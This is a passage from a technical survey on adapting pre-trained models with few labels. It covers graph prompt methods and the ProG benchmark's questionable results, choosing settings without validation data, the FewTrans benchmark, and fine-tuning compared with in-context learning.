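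## Graph neural networks

Prompts can also adapt networks that work on graphs. In node classification, the task is to label the nodes of one large graph, for example with the subject of each paper in a citation network. In graph classification, each example is a whole graph. It could be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and the task might be to predict whether it is toxic. In both cases, each layer of the backbone does one round of message passing, which updates the vector h_v of every node v:

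h_v ← COMBINE(h_v, AGGREGATE({h_u : u is a neighbour of v}))

After k layers, a node's vector depends on everything within k links of that node. To classify a whole graph, the network pools the vectors of all the graph's nodes into one, often by averaging them.

### When linked nodes have different labels

Pre-training on link prediction teaches a network to give linked nodes similar vectors. This suits homophilic graphs such as citation networks, where papers mostly cite others on the same subject. In a heterophilic graph, linked nodes usually have different labels. Texas and Wisconsin are common heterophilic test cases. Both are small collections of university web pages, labelled as student, project, course, staff or faculty.

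Suppose two student pages, A and C, both link to a faculty page, B, but not to each other. Each page has two features, the number of words about coursework and the number about research. A and C have (6, 0) and B has (0, 6). A one-layer network that averages each page with its neighbours gives

h_A = (3, 3), h_B = (4, 2), h_C = (3, 3)

The faculty page now has more of the coursework feature than the student pages. A classifier that learned on a homophilic graph to associate coursework with students would misclassify all three pages, or come close to doing so.

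Link prediction can make this worse because it trains the network to make A more similar to B than to C. But A and C have the same words and the same neighbour, so the network always gives them identical vectors. It can get closest to the objective by making B's vector identical too, which would erase the difference between students and faculty.

### Molecules and proteins

In an early large study, *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed that graph pre-training can do harm even when it uses relevant labels. They built pre-training collections of 2 million molecules and 395,000 protein graphs, then compared fine-tuned networks with the same networks trained from scratch.

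One seemingly strong strategy trained the network to predict many known properties of whole molecules or proteins at once, using up to 5,000 prediction tasks. The average gain was small, and the pre-trained network did worse than one with no pre-training on 2 of 8 molecular datasets and 13 of 40 protein tasks. If pre-training had no effect, it would still look worse on about 20 of the 40 protein tasks by chance. The counts are therefore consistent with a small average benefit that varies a lot between tasks, but they don't show how large the losses were or how many were more than noise.

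Hu and colleagues think the problem is that labels for whole graphs provide little information about individual nodes. Suppose a molecule has one atom of each of two types, and its pooled vector, the average of its atom vectors, should be (1, 1). Atom vectors of (2, 0) and (0, 2) have that average, but so do (5, −3) and (−3, 5). For a new molecule with two atoms of the first type and one of the second, the first pair gives (1.33, 0.67) and the second gives (2.33, −0.33). Pre-training on the original molecule provides no basis for choosing between them.

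Their remedy was to pre-train the network on nodes first and then on whole-graph properties. In the node stage, the network either predicted hidden attributes, such as an atom's type, or matched each node's neighbourhood to the wider structure around it. The combination raised average AUC by up to 9.4 points over no pre-training and by up to 5.2 points over whole-graph pre-training alone, and caused no negative transfer on the tasks they tested. Pre-training only on nodes gave limited gains and could also cause negative transfer. These results support their explanation, although the combination also gave the network an extra stage of training.

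The review *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still treats the harm from careless pre-training as the main practical lesson of this research.

### Four ways to prompt a graph

Hu and colleagues changed the pre-training. Graph prompts instead keep the pre-trained network fixed and change its input or reformulate the task, as prompts for text and images do. *ProG* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes and compares the best-known designs. The three web pages can illustrate these designs if A and B have labels and the task is to classify C.

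GPPT, from 2022, turns node classification into link prediction. It gives each class c a learned vector e_c, as if the class were another node, and picks the class with the most probable link to node v:

ŷ = argmax_c σ(e_c · s_v)

Here s_v describes the node and its surroundings, and σ turns a score into a probability. If s_v is h_v, training could produce the vectors (0, 1) for students and (0.6, 0) for faculty. Page A then scores 3 for student and 1.8 for faculty, while B scores 2 and 2.4. These scores classify both pages correctly. C has the same scores as A, so GPPT classifies C as a student page.

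GraphPrompt compares subgraphs, as its pre-training on links did. It multiplies each node's features by a learned vector p before adding up the nodes around v:

s_v = Σ_u p ⊙ h_u

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The method then assigns v to the class whose labelled examples have the most similar s. With p = (1, 1), the sums are (7, 5) for the student page and (10, 8) for the faculty page, and their cosine similarity is 0.9985. No choice of p brings the similarity below 0.998, because p can only rescale features that message passing has already blended. C still gets the right label because it is identical to A, but a small difference between two student pages could easily outweigh the difference between the classes.

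GPF adds the same learned vector to the input features of every node:

x_v′ = x_v + p

With p = (−3, −2), the network's averages become (0, 1) for both student pages and (1, 0) for the faculty page, so the similarity between student and faculty pages is zero. In this simple network, a linear head with learned offsets could have the same effect, since W(h + p) + b = Wh + (Wp + b). In a network with nonlinear layers, GPF can make changes that the head's offsets can't reproduce. A later version, GPF-plus, gives each node its own mixture of several learned vectors.

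All in One adds learned nodes, called tokens, to the graph itself. The strength of the link between token k and node v is

w_kv = σ(p_k · x_v) if this exceeds a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise

For a token with features (0, 18) and δ = 0.6, the strength is almost exactly 1 for the faculty page, B, and 0.5 for the student pages, so the token links only to B. Including the token changes B's average from (4, 2) to (3, 6), while the student pages stay at (3, 3). Unlike GPF, All in One can therefore treat research-heavy pages differently from the rest.

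Zi and colleagues also tested how well prompts could imitate changes to a graph, such as deleting nodes or links or hiding features. The prompts removed between 76% (GPF) and 95% (All in One) of the difference these changes made to the network's vectors. A good prompt can therefore reproduce most of the effect of such changes, but the test did not measure whether one label per class is enough to find that prompt.

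### The ProG benchmark

The main experiments covered seven node-classification datasets and eight graph-classification datasets. Zi and colleagues used a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, and pre-trained it in six ways. Two methods predicted links, DGI matched nodes to a summary of the whole graph, GraphMAE reconstructed hidden node features, GraphCL compared altered versions of a graph, and SimGRACE compared altered versions of the GCN. The researchers tuned every method by random search, drew five sets of labelled examples for each task, and counted negative transfer whenever an adapted network scored below a GCN trained from scratch.

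The table gives their accuracy in percent for node classification with one label per class.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Wisconsin | Texas | Actor | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN from scratch | 26.6 | 21.8 | 39.4 | 41.6 | 38.0 | 20.6 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.6 | 35.1 | 46.7 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 20.7 | 16.2 |
| GPPT | 43.2 | 37.3 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 31.8 | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| GraphPrompt | 56.7 | 53.2 | 39.7 | 83.8 | 33.3 | 25.3 | 75.7 |
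| All in One | 52.4 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 78.2 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 13.2 |
| GPF | 38.6 | 31.2 | 50.0 | 88.7 | 87.4 | 28.7 | 78.4 |
| GPF-plus | 55.8 | 59.7 | 46.6 | 91.0 | 95.8 | 29.3 | 72.0 |

Prompts seem to do far better than fine-tuning, especially on the heterophilic graphs (Wisconsin, Texas and Actor). But every row except the first shows the best result from six pre-training methods, which the researchers present as an upper bound. If six methods were equally good and their measured scores varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would exceed the average by about 13 points through luck. Someone with one label per class also has no spare labels to choose among six pre-trained networks.

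Averaging over the six changes some of the conclusions. On Cora, GPF-plus scored from 17.3% to 55.8% and averaged 35.2%, below fine-tuning's 38.8%. Fine-tuning also averaged higher on Pubmed (42.2% versus 40.5%), but GPF-plus kept a clear lead on Citeseer (36.2% versus 24.2%).

For graph classification, the summary table also understates how well fine-tuning performs. On four of the eight datasets, the detailed results include a fine-tuned network that performs better than the one in the summary.

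| Dataset | GCN from scratch | Fine-tuning, summary | Fine-tuning, best of six | All in One, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B (film casts) | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 60.1 |
| COLLAB (research collaborations) | 47.2 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 51.7 |
| PROTEINS | 56.4 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| ENZYMES | 20.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| DD (proteins) | 55.3 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 65.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 79.9 |
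| COX2 (molecules) | 27.1 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| BZR (molecules) | 25.8 | 34.7 | 72.1 | 79.2 |

With the correct figures, All in One beats fine-tuning on five datasets, ties on one and loses narrowly on two. The largest apparent gains over training from scratch, on COX2 and BZR, are also doubtful. Both datasets have two classes, so random guessing would get about 50%, yet the GCN got about 26%. This can happen when one class is much more common and the model mostly predicts the other. A model could then score over 70% by always predicting the common class, without having learned anything about molecules.

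Zi and colleagues highlight two reductions in the rate of negative transfer, each for a single pre-training method. The rate fell from 43% to 0% on node tasks for GraphMAE with GPF-plus, and from 38% to 0% on graph tasks for SimGRACE with All in One. The next table counts negative transfer for all six pre-training methods, using the accuracy figures.

| Pre-training | Nodes, fine-tuning | Nodes, GPF-plus | Graphs, fine-tuning | Graphs, All in One |
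|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGI | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| GraphMAE | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Links, GPPT's version | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Links, GraphPrompt's version | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| GraphCL | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| SimGRACE | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 19 of 42 (45%) | 6 of 42 (14%) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |

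Three of these counts differ from the published rates, which don't match the accuracy figures beside them. For example, GraphMAE with fine-tuning did worse than the GCN on four of seven datasets, which is 57%, not the published 43%. Across all six methods, prompts still reduced negative transfer by more than half, but they didn't eliminate it. After GraphMAE pre-training, All in One caused negative transfer in two cases where fine-tuning had not. Many of the counted losses are tiny, such as a drop from 47.23% to 47.20%.

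These results give only mixed support to the idea that link prediction causes negative transfer on heterophilic graphs. On Wisconsin, fine-tuning did worse than training from scratch after all six kinds of pre-training, by 0.9 to 7.7 points. But the smallest drop came after one of the two link-prediction methods, and both helped on Texas. Zi and colleagues conclude that node-level pre-training suits node tasks and graph-level pre-training suits graph tasks. With GPF-plus, however, link prediction caused no negative transfer on node tasks, while DGI, a node-level method, caused it in two cases.

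### A score of 78% from 40 labels

The most surprising results are on ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 computer-science papers in 40 subjects. With one labelled paper per subject, the GCN trained from scratch scored 11.0% and the best fine-tuned network scored 16.2%. GPF, which trains a prompt of 128 numbers and a small classifier, scored 78.4%. With five labelled papers per subject, GraphPrompt scored 85.4%.

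These scores are higher than ordinary supervised training achieves on the same dataset. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) reports 69.9% for a GCN, 72.0% for Graphormer (a transformer for graphs), and 75.5% for a tuned Llama model with 13 billion weights. It would be surprising if a frozen GCN with 40 labels beat all three.

Zi and colleagues take the result as a sign that these methods scale well to large graphs. Differences in the choice of test papers could account for some points, but fine-tuning scored only 16.2% on the same benchmark. The researchers also turned each node into a small graph of its surroundings so that GPF could classify it, which may be another cause. That can't be the whole explanation, since All in One also works on such small graphs and scored 13.2%.

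GraphPrompt's results on Texas suggest a fault in the evaluation. With three labels for each of the five classes, its accuracy was 0.5%, while guessing would give about 20%. With one label per class and DGI pre-training, its accuracy over five draws averaged 31.0%, with a standard deviation of 37.3 points. Accuracies of 76% in two draws and zero in the other three would give roughly these figures, and the results for the other five kinds of pre-training follow the same pattern. Accuracy this close to zero could occur if the labels used for scoring didn't match those used for training, or if nearly all the scored pages in a draw belonged to one class. Neither explanation has been established, and a fault on Texas wouldn't prove one on ogbn-arxiv.

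A useful check would be to train an ordinary classifier on the same small graphs, without a prompt, and score it with the same code. If it also reached 78%, the prompt would not be the cause of that score. Until someone explains the ogbn-arxiv scores, they are poor evidence that graph prompts work.

### Prompts against a tuned classifier

*One Prompt Fits All* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison that ProG lacks, a linear probe on the same frozen network. It uses nine node-classification datasets with one label per class, and networks pre-trained with DGI, GRACE (which compares altered versions of a graph) or GraphMAE. Each result is an average of 100 runs.

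Across the 27 combinations of dataset and pre-training, the probe beat GPPT in 25, GPF in 24, All in One and GPF-plus in 23 each, and GraphPrompt in 21. Many differences were small, and individual runs varied by around 10 points on some datasets. But prompts would not lose to such a simple method so often if they were as good as ProG suggests.

The two studies share several datasets and two kinds of pre-training, so their results for GPF-plus are easy to compare.

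| Pre-training and study | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Wisconsin | Texas | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGI, Zi and colleagues | 17.3 | 26.6 | 34.0 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 22.4 |
| DGI, Huang and colleagues | 48.7 | 44.9 | 52.6 | 22.8 | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| GraphMAE, Zi and colleagues | 54.3 | 59.7 | 46.6 | 89.2 | 94.1 | 26.6 |
| GraphMAE, Huang and colleagues | 43.3 | 40.2 | 52.9 | 26.8 | 34.8 | 20.4 |

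The large gains on Wisconsin and Texas disappear in the newer study. The newer test isn't simply harder, because GPF-plus did much better in it on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed after DGI pre-training. In an early guide to the *ProG* software library, the developers warned that absolute scores "won't mean much" because they depend on the pre-trained network. This dependence may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not a fall from 94% to 35%.

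Huang and colleagues also explain why some prompts resemble a linear probe. If a prompt applies a linear change to the network's output h and a linear classifier follows, then

W_C(W_T h + b_T) = (W_C W_T)h + W_C b_T

which is just another linear classifier. GPPT's answer to the web-page example was of this kind. Huang and colleagues go further and claim that training follows the same path in both cases, but this isn't true in general. A product a·b can take the same values as a single weight w, but a small gradient step changes the product a² + b² times as much. With few labels, the two paths can therefore end at different classifiers.

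They argue that a prompt should therefore change the network's input and leave the classifier to fit the labels. Their method, UniPrompt, builds a second set of links between nodes with similar features and learns how strong each link should be. On the three web pages, it would link A to C and leave B alone. If these links replaced the original ones, the averages would be (6, 0), (0, 6) and (6, 0), and the classes would be clearly separate again. UniPrompt blends the new links Ã into the graph gradually:

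Â ← τÂ + (1 − τ)Ã

After 1,000 updates, the original links would still have 37% of the weight with τ = 0.999 and 90% with τ = 0.9999. Results on heterophilic graphs improved only with the lower values of τ, while results on homophilic graphs were good with the original links almost unchanged.

UniPrompt beat the linear probe in 24 of the 27 combinations. With DGI, it raised accuracy from 28.7% to 58.8% on Wisconsin and from 36.2% to 48.2% on Texas, but it made almost no difference on Cora (49.8% and 50.0%). This is better evidence that misleading links cause harm, since changing the links helped most where neighbours have different labels. However, the new links come from the nodes' own features. Testing a classifier that used only those features, without the graph or pre-training, would show how much of the gain depends on the pre-trained network.

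### Which findings hold up in 2026

Newer tests also show a much smaller advantage for prompts than ProG did. *Beyond Fixed Prompt Configuration* (2026) compares methods on five datasets after link-prediction pre-training designed for GPPT. Fine-tuning beat GPPT on all five and GPF on four. GPF-plus scored highest of these methods on every dataset, but its lead over fine-tuning was 0.04 to 1.96 points, often less than the variation between runs.

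*Unified Graph Prompt Learning via Low-Rank Graph Message Prompting* (2026) changes the messages that nodes pass to each other, and reports better results than GPPT, GraphPrompt, GPF, All in One and UniPrompt. The improvement over UniPrompt is more impressive than the improvements over the other four, which mean little if a linear probe usually beats those methods too.

Another approach is to learn from the graph's unlabelled nodes. In *GFMate*, Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026) represent each class by the average vector of its labelled nodes and learn a correction to that average. For each unlabelled node, they find the class it resembles least, ȳ, and add the loss −log(1 − p_ȳ), which lowers that class's probability. Training on guesses of the nodes' correct classes often made the results much worse. Ruling out one class is safer, because with 40 classes even a random choice would rule out a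 wrong class 97.5% of the time. They report improvements of up to 30.63% across 12 datasets. Part of the advantage may come from the extra data, since the older prompts used unlabelled nodes only as context for the labelled ones.

Some of the benefit of pre-training seems real when each class has only one labeled example. Huang and colleagues list earlier results for networks pre-trained on other graphs. In those results, as in ProG, GPF beat a GCN trained from scratch on Cora when each class had one labeled example, but lost to it when each class had five.

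| Labels per class on Cora | GCN, ProG | GPF, ProG | GCN, *One Prompt Fits All* | GPF, *One Prompt Fits All* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6 | 38.6 | 28.6 | 37.8 |
| 5 | 50.3 | 35.4 | 60.2 | 51.2 |

This is negative transfer that appears as labels accumulate, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments with damaged source data. It doesn't always occur. With five labels on Citeseer, GPF was 16 points behind the GCN in ProG but 11 points ahead in the other results, and GPF-plus stayed ahead on Cora in ProG. Anyone using a graph prompt should therefore compare it with both a linear probe and a network trained from scratch, and repeat the comparison when more labels are available.

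## Comparing the remedies when labels are scarce

Most remedies have at least one setting to choose, such as a learning rate, a penalty strength or the wording of a prompt. People with plenty of labels set some aside as validation data, try several settings and keep the best. The growers could hold back one photograph per disease, but ten photographs are too few to compare settings reliably. If a setting's true accuracy is 80%, its score on ten photographs has a standard error of about 13 points. If the growers tried 27 such settings and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would get all ten right by luck.

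The result also depends on which examples happen to be labeled. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2-small, a Meta image model pre-trained without labels, on satellite photographs with one label per class. The 95% range of its accuracy ran from below 50% to above 80%. Many published comparisons use three or fewer draws of labeled examples, so a different draw could change which method scores best. Over ten draws from the same dataset, the best learning rate for the backbone also varied 25-fold, and the best number of passes through the data ranged from 15 to 40.

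### Choosing settings without validation data

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, tested how well people can choose settings using only the training examples. They gave nine language models, with 82 million to 175 billion weights, five examples of a kind of fact, such as people's birthplaces, and asked for the same fact about someone else. They had about 12 prompts to choose from for each of 41 kinds of fact. In leave-one-out cross-validation, they put four examples in the prompt and measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer for the fifth. They repeated this with each example left out in turn and kept the prompt with the best average. Another method scored each example using only the ones before it.

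Both methods of choosing a prompt were only slightly better than picking one at random. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. With the largest model, GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. There was also about a 27% chance that the chosen prompt would score around 13 points below average. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help. These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording, but labels are just as scarce.

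Fine-tuning results can also depend on having validation data to choose the settings. ADAPET, a successor to PET, had a published average of 77.3 on the SuperGLUE language tasks with 32 examples per task. Perez and colleagues varied two of its settings, the stopping time and the share of words hidden during training. The best settings averaged 77.2, randomly chosen settings 73.9, and settings chosen by cross-validation 73.0. The cross-validation score is below the 74.1 published for PET, so ADAPET's lead seems to depend on validation data. But Perez and colleagues doubt that PET was designed without validation data either, so the comparison may be unfair to ADAPET.

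Even zero-shot scores can depend on labels, since CLIP's developers tuned its ImageNet prompts on 1.28 million labelled images.

Cross-validation can work well when there is only one number to choose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied classifiers that represent each class by a mixture of two vectors, CLIP's text vector t for the class name and the average μ of the labelled images' vectors:

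p(λ) = λμ + (1 − λ)t

This resembles the growers' estimate of spot length, with the class name in place of the regional survey. The λ that minimises the expected squared error also has the same form:

λ* = g²/(g² + v)

Here g is the distance from the text vector to the true average of the class's images, and v is the expected squared error of μ. In 950 tests, classifiers using this formula were on average 8.5 points less accurate than those using the best λ. The formula does worse because CLIP's text and image vectors lie in different regions. About 78% of the squared distance between them comes from an offset that all classes share, which hardly affects which class scores highest. The formula treats this offset as an error in the text, so it sets λ close to 1 and gives the class names almost no weight.

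Choosing λ by leave-one-out accuracy instead came within 0.9 points of the best value. The growers would base this choice on 50 predictions, one for each photograph. Choosing a separate λ for each disease would leave only five predictions per choice, and Li and colleagues found separate values did worse.

### A penalty that sets its own strength

Even the best possible mixture did worse than two linear probes that need no validation data. One of them, CLAP, comes from Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*. It uses CLIP's text vectors as the starting weights of the head and penalises moving away from them. In simplified form, the loss is

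L = L_classification + Σ_c β_c‖w_c − t_c‖²

where w_c holds the head's weights for class c and t_c is the class's text vector. The strength β_c is the average probability that zero-shot CLIP gives to the right answer on that class's labelled images. If this average is 0.7 for rust and 0.1 for scab, the penalty is seven times as strong for rust. The head can therefore move furthest for the diseases whose names CLIP understands least.

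In experiments by Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, the starting weights mattered most. Averaged over 11 datasets with one label per class, a probe with random starting weights scored 30.4% and one that started from the text vectors scored 61.3%. The penalty raised this to 62.8%. With 16 labels per class, it added only 0.2 points. The researchers used the same settings for every dataset. When they gave earlier methods the best settings from a different dataset, those methods scored up to 21% below the simple probe.

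They also compared CLAP with fine-tuning methods on ImageNet, using CLIP's ViT-Base and eight labeled images per class. The fine-tuning methods trained on four of those images and used the other four for validation, while the probes trained on all eight.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.7 | 57.2 |
| Linear probe, random start | 56.6 | 36.8 |
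| Linear probe, text start | 68.5 | 54.2 |
| CLAP | 71.8 | 59.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Averaging old and new weights (WiSE-FT) | 71.2 | 60.6 |

The regularisation penalty helped here on both ordinary and shifted images. Without it, the probe did worse than zero-shot CLIP on shifted images, even though its backbone was frozen. But the comparison used 8,000 labelled photographs, eight for each of 1,000 classes, and the results for the three fine-tuning methods come from an earlier paper.

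### The FewTrans benchmark

Luo and colleagues built FewTrans, published in March 2026, to reduce the effects of lucky draws and lucky settings. Its ten datasets are the plant-disease collection and nine others, which cover sketches, textures, everyday objects, flowers, human actions, satellite photographs, quick drawings, fungi and aircraft. The researchers drew 600 tasks from each dataset, again with at most ten labelled images per class. With so many tasks, the average scores have a margin of error of about one point.

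One remedy is to train the model with every combination in a grid of learning rates and training lengths, then average the scores that the resulting classifiers give to each class. Suppose three classifiers see a photograph of rust, a plant disease, and their scores for rust minus their scores for scab, another disease, are 3, 1 and −2. The average difference is 0.67, so the combined prediction is correctly rust, even though one classifier predicted scab. In a test on satellite photographs with one label per class, nine separate settings scored from 42.5% to 71.0%, with an average of 60.0%. Combining classifiers gave about 70%.

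With CLIP's image network alone, a linear probe averaged 77.2% over the ten datasets, while full fine-tuning averaged 81.0% and LoRA 81.2%. Five other parameter-efficient methods scored between 81.2% and 82.1%. TSA, a set of small adapters, scored highest at 82.3%.

Other tests used both of CLIP's networks, so the model could also recognize novel classes from their names. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the ten datasets and shows accuracy on the novel plant diseases separately.

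| Method | Base classes | Novel classes | Novel plant diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.1 | 69.3 | 59.2 |
| CoOp | 80.1 | 66.8 | 65.0 |
| ProGrad | 80.2 | 67.6 | 65.7 |
| Prompt vectors for images (VPT) | 80.5 | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| Prompt vectors for images and text (MaPLe) | 81.1 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| KgCoOp | 81.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 |
| CoCoOp | 81.5 | 64.4 | 59.4 |
| Fine-tuning the image network | 82.9 | 70.6 | 67.5 |
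| Fine-tuning the text network | 83.8 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning both | 82.7 | 71.3 | 68.9 |

All six prompt methods did worse on novel classes than CLIP without further training, while full fine-tuning of both networks did two points better. This is surprising because prompts leave CLIP's weights unchanged and fine-tuning could change all of them. One likely reason is that fine-tuning also used the class names here, so it didn't need a new head whose early errors could distort the backbone.

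The results behind these averages vary by dataset. On plant diseases, four of the six prompt methods clearly improved accuracy on novel classes. CoCoOp's low average conflicts with its designers' results, in which it did far better than CoOp on novel classes. They trained it on many classes with 16 labels each, whereas the small tasks in FewTrans may give its extra network too little data to learn from.

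The choice of pre-trained model mattered more than the choice among the better methods. With full fine-tuning, DINOv2-base reached 91.8% on plant diseases, while CLIP's image network reached 83.7%. CLIP had nearly three times as many training images as DINOv2, so the size of the pre-training dataset can't fully explain the gap, although Luo and colleagues attribute such differences to it.

FewTrans has no baseline trained from scratch, so it can't measure negative transfer. Its novel classes come from the same dataset as the base classes, so it doesn't show whether a model fine-tuned on one dataset, such as leaves, can still recognise classes from another, such as dogs.

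### Does full fine-tuning avoid overfitting?

Luo and colleagues say that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms parameter-efficient methods without overfitting, but their results support the claim of better performance only for prompts on CLIP's two networks. In the image-only tests, full fine-tuning scored lower than every parameter-efficient method except the linear probe. LoRA also scored higher than full fine-tuning in a separate comparison on 6,000 paired tasks, by 77.66% to 76.81%. LoRA led on nine of the ten datasets, while full fine-tuning led on plant disease by 0.83 points. All four statistically significant differences favoured LoRA. These differences are small enough that one could reasonably choose between the two methods based on memory or convenience.

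The evidence on overfitting depends on the learning rates tested. Luo and colleagues first found good settings on a separate, held-out dataset, then built the grid around them, with learning rates from one-fifth to five times the best one. The growers could not have found these settings from their 50 labels. Outside the good range, accuracy on one satellite task became erratic and often fell by half or more. The results therefore show only that full fine-tuning can work with few labels when most of the settings are reasonable, and that averaging protects against some bad ones.

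The learning rate may also explain why the weights changed so little. In its first step, Adam moves almost every weight by the learning rate η, so a block with N weights moves a distance of about η√N. For a ViT-Base block with 7.1 million weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, that is about 0.027. Luo and colleagues measured total changes of 0.01 to 0.07, which one would expect from a short run at a low learning rate. Their measurements therefore don't show that full fine-tuning always stays close to the pre-trained weights.

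Luo and colleagues suggest that LoRA's larger weight changes may move the model to a sharper region of the loss and cause overfitting, but LoRA scored slightly better, which is evidence against this explanation. Full fine-tuning also changed the features in the last layers more than LoRA did, despite its smaller weight changes.

Comparisons between parameter-efficient methods also depend on the learning rate. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tuned plain LoRA and nine variants on language models, and the best scores were all within 1–2% of each other. LoRA can also be more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), where models classify prompts as safe or unsafe, a learning rate chosen in advance left LoRA 3.4 points below its best score and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points below.

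The growers could use Luo and colleagues' averaging method, which needs no validation labels. Running it on 600 tasks with full fine-tuning took 13.3 hours on one graphics card, or about 80 seconds per task. The growers would still need a sensible centre for the grid, perhaps from a public collection of leaf photographs.

### Rare class names

Luo and colleagues attribute zero-shot CLIP's low scores on fungi and plant diseases to rare class names. Many of the fungi have Latin names. They found that datasets with rarer class names gained more from fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of −0.881 between how common the names were and the size of the gain. This correlation and its p-value of 0.0039 are consistent with a sample of eight datasets, not ten.

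The correlation is strong, but datasets with rare class names may also have unusual images. Fine-tuning both networks raised accuracy by 24 points on satellite photographs, whose classes include common names such as "forest" and "river", but by only 16 points on fungi. A better test would keep the images the same and replace each rare name with a description in common words.

Leaving out the class names may work better for identifying plant diseases. With full fine-tuning, the image network alone scored 83.7% on this task, compared with 77.2% for both networks together.

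### Fine-tuning or examples in the prompt?

Putting labelled examples in a language model's prompt can't cause lasting forgetting. Early studies suggested that it also handled shifted inputs better than fine-tuning, but they often compared a huge prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared both methods on the same seven versions of the language model OPT, which had 125 million to 30 billion weights. Each method used 16 examples, and the researchers repeated the comparison with ten different draws.

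Two of the tasks were to judge whether one sentence implies another. The shifted inputs were sentence pairs that share most of their words, which can mislead a model that relies on word overlap. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge".

On ordinary inputs, the two methods had similar accuracy. The table shows fine-tuning's average lead on the shifted pairs, in percentage points.

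| Training task | 6.7 billion weights | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | +12 | +11 | −2 |
| MNLI | +9 | +8 | 0 |

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also did better in the largest model. Their conclusion seems to depend on using the shifted test itself to choose when to stop training. The figures in the table come from choosing the stopping point on ordinary inputs, but this still took a large labelled evaluation set. In another experiment, 50 labelled examples were enough to find a good stopping point, but the growers would need all their photographs for that.

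Results also varied widely between draws. On a third task, spotting duplicate questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat a rule that always gives the most common answer.

Examples in the prompt had a clearer advantage when the model had to reason from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about invented people and things, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. In one test, the model was given descriptions of invented celebrities and had to name the celebrity each one described. It was nearly always right when the facts were in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

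The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had been answers during training, much as a fine-tuned image classifier prefers the classes it was trained on. So its near-zero score doesn't prove that it failed to learn the facts. Fine-tuning did much better when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn after being given the facts in a prompt. On several tests, it then matched or beat putting the facts in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues tested only this model.

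The two studies don't contradict each other, because learning to sort inputs into classes is different from learning facts and drawing conclusions from them. The growers' task is closer to sorting, though neither study used images.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites reports that models fine-tuned to do a task without examples became worse at using them. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss by keeping both the original and the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model reads that answer before giving its own. Across 19 pairs of models, the method kept general abilities within 2.2 points of the original model's on average. It scored about two points below the fine-tuned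 models on a mathematics test and a coding test. The drawback is that every question requires running both models.

### The remedies side by side

The last column of this table rates the evidence for each remedy on tasks with few labels, which is often weaker than the evidence on tasks with thousands of labels.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs | Evidence with few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
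| Training the head first | Backbone features, from a new head's early errors | A second stage of training | Fair; about 1.5 points better than full fine-tuning with eight labels per class |
| Penalty on weight changes (L2-SP, EWC) | Old abilities | A strength to choose; EWC also needs old data | Weak; L2-SP gave mixed results on new tasks |
| Penalty on a head built from class names (CLAP) | CLIP's accuracy on shifted images | Depends on class names that CLIP understands | Good; gains over 11 datasets with fixed settings |
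| Protecting useful features or weakening poor ones (DELTA, BSS) | Accuracy on the new task | Strengths to choose | Fair; gains on five datasets, some with four to six images per class |
| Averaging old and new weights | Accuracy on shifted images | A mixing ratio to choose; needs a useful starting head | Fair; a clear gain with eight labels per class, but on 1,000 classes |
| Replay | Old abilities, and sometimes accuracy on the new task | General data and more training | Very weak; the main tests used millions of target tokens |
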